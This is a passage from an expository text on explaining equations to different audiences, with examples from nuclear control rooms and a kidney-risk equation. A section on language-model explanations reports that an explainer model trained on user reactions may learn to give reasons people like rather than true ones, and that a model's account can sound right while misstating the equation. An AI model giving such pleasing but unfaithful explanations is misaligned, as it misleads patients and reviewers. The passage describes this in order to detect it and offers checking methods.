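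Operators also have to relate the plant's purpose to its machinery. Broniatowski recommends an abstraction hierarchy, an idea from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, in which each level describes how the plant achieves the level above. Operators keep the fuel intact by removing heat, remove heat by keeping water flowing, and keep water flowing with pumps. They can look down the hierarchy towards the pumps to find out why the margin is falling, and up towards the fuel to see why it matters. An equation has no such levels. It contains the flow rate but not the pump, so the display's designers have to show how the two are connected.

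In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an accurate display misled the operators. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. After the accident, the NRC required plants to display the most important safety readings together so that a crew could quickly judge the state of the plant. Displaying a critical heat flux (CHF) margin requires the same care, because operators could easily mistake a calculated value for a measurement.

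Designers can find such misunderstandings by watching operators at work. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has a full-scale control room simulator where operators from working plants try out new displays before a plant installs them.

### Accounts written by a language model

A language model can put an equation into plain words for any reader in seconds, but its account may sound right without matching the equation. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen with a separate model trained to explain a self-driving car. If the car wrongly stops whenever it rains, but passengers prefer to hear that it stopped for a red light, a model trained on their reactions may learn to give that reason.

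The KAN equation for fuel temperature is a good test of this problem because it gets the effect of conductivity backwards. A faithful explanation would include the equation's prediction that fuel gets hotter as conductivity rises. A language model trained on some physics might instead write that better conduction cools the fuel, which is true of real fuel rods but isn't what the equation predicts. That explanation would sound more sensible, but the reader would miss the fault.

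Winikoff and colleagues suggest checking an explanation by changing the reasons it gives and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes too. This works especially well for an equation, because a reviewer can often settle the matter for every possible input. Suppose a language model writes this for the woman: "Your risk is 14%, mainly because you have diabetes. It would be lower with less dye, and below 100 ml it is negligible. Using less dye would protect your kidneys." A reviewer can separate the claims and check each one:

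| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is 14% | 2 + 9 + 3 = 14 | Correct |
| Diabetes is the main reason | Diabetes adds 3 points, dye load adds 9 | Wrong |
| The prediction falls with less dye | 3/G is positive for every GFR | Correct for all patients |
| Below 100 ml the risk is negligible | At 100 ml the prediction is 11% | Wrong |
| Using less dye would protect her kidneys | The equation doesn't show cause and effect | Needs other evidence |

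The reviewer also has to look for missing information, such as a warning that the patient is outside the tested range, because an account can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

Current language models would probably get this arithmetic right nearly every time, so they are more likely to emphasize the wrong things, leave things out or add causes. A hospital can reduce all of these errors by having ordinary software calculate the numbers, rank the contributions and check the range, and using the language model only to put the results into words. The hospital should still have reviewers check a random sample of the accounts. If they find no serious errors in 300, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below 1%, but only for the version of the language model they tested and for similar patients.

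These checks show whether an explanation matches the equation but not whether the equation is right, and a very clear explanation of a wrong equation could do more harm than a confusing one.

### Contradiction and persuasion

Two explanations based on the same equation can contradict each other. Suppose the hospital gives extra fluids to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%. Another patient with diabetes has a GFR of 50 and needs 170 ml of dye. A doctor using the software would give him the fluids, because the equation puts his risk at 15.2%. A nurse using the points card would not, because the card rounds his dye load down from 3.4 to 3 and gives a risk of 14%.

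The hospital could make the card always round up, which would be safer but would give some people fluids they don't need. Either way, it can run thousands of past cases through every version and count how often the decision changes. Each version should show the number of the equation it came from, so staff can withdraw old cards when the equation changes.

Gomes and colleagues imagine a model that finds cancer on X-rays and suggest an explanation for each audience. A cancer specialist would learn that certain clumps of cells look denser than their surroundings, and an AI engineer would see a map of the areas the model focuses on. Regulators would get a detailed account of how it reaches a diagnosis. The patient, who "must feel confident in the diagnosis", would see X-rays that the model and human experts had labelled the same way. This last explanation is wrongly aimed at persuading the patient.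 A patient whose scan is unclear should feel uncertain, and a few well-chosen examples of agreement would hide how often the model and the experts disagree. Gilpin and colleagues warn about systems that win people's trust without deserving it, and compare them with websites designed to trick their users.

Wording can also persuade, especially in the gist, which is the part of an explanation that helps people most and is easiest to slant. "86 out of 100 people have no kidney injury" and "14 out of 100 have one" are the same prediction, but the first sounds more reassuring, so a patient should see both. Calling 14% "low" is a judgement she may not share, particularly if her kidneys are already weak.

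Every version has to omit something. One way to judge an omission is to show a sample of readers the missing information after they have decided. If hardly anyone changes their mind, the omission was probably harmless. But if many patients change their minds on learning that nobody has tested whether less dye prevents injuries, that fact belongs in the patient's version. Readers should also be able to ask for the other versions, since a patient may be a doctor or an engineer.

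### Testing an explanation by the reader's task

The hospital should test each version on the people it is for, using the work they actually do:

| Audience | Test |
|---|---|
| Regulator | Find a fault planted in the equation, its range or its evidence |
| Engineer | Install the equation so that it passes test cases the engineer has not seen |
| Clinician | Decide on treatment in realistic cases, including some where the prediction is wrong |
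| Patient | Describe the options and their risks in her own words, then make a choice that fits her priorities |

The clinician's test has to include faulty predictions. Otherwise, as in the study of strep throat screening, anything that makes people agree with the model will score well. A comparison group should see only the predicted risk, to check whether the explanation adds anything.

The tests should also reproduce the conditions of the job. A regulator can have weeks, but a doctor should have the usual few minutes, and an operator should be in a simulator with other alarms sounding. The hospital shouldn't treat a patient's agreement to the scan as a sign that the explanation worked, because a patient who understands it may reasonably decline.
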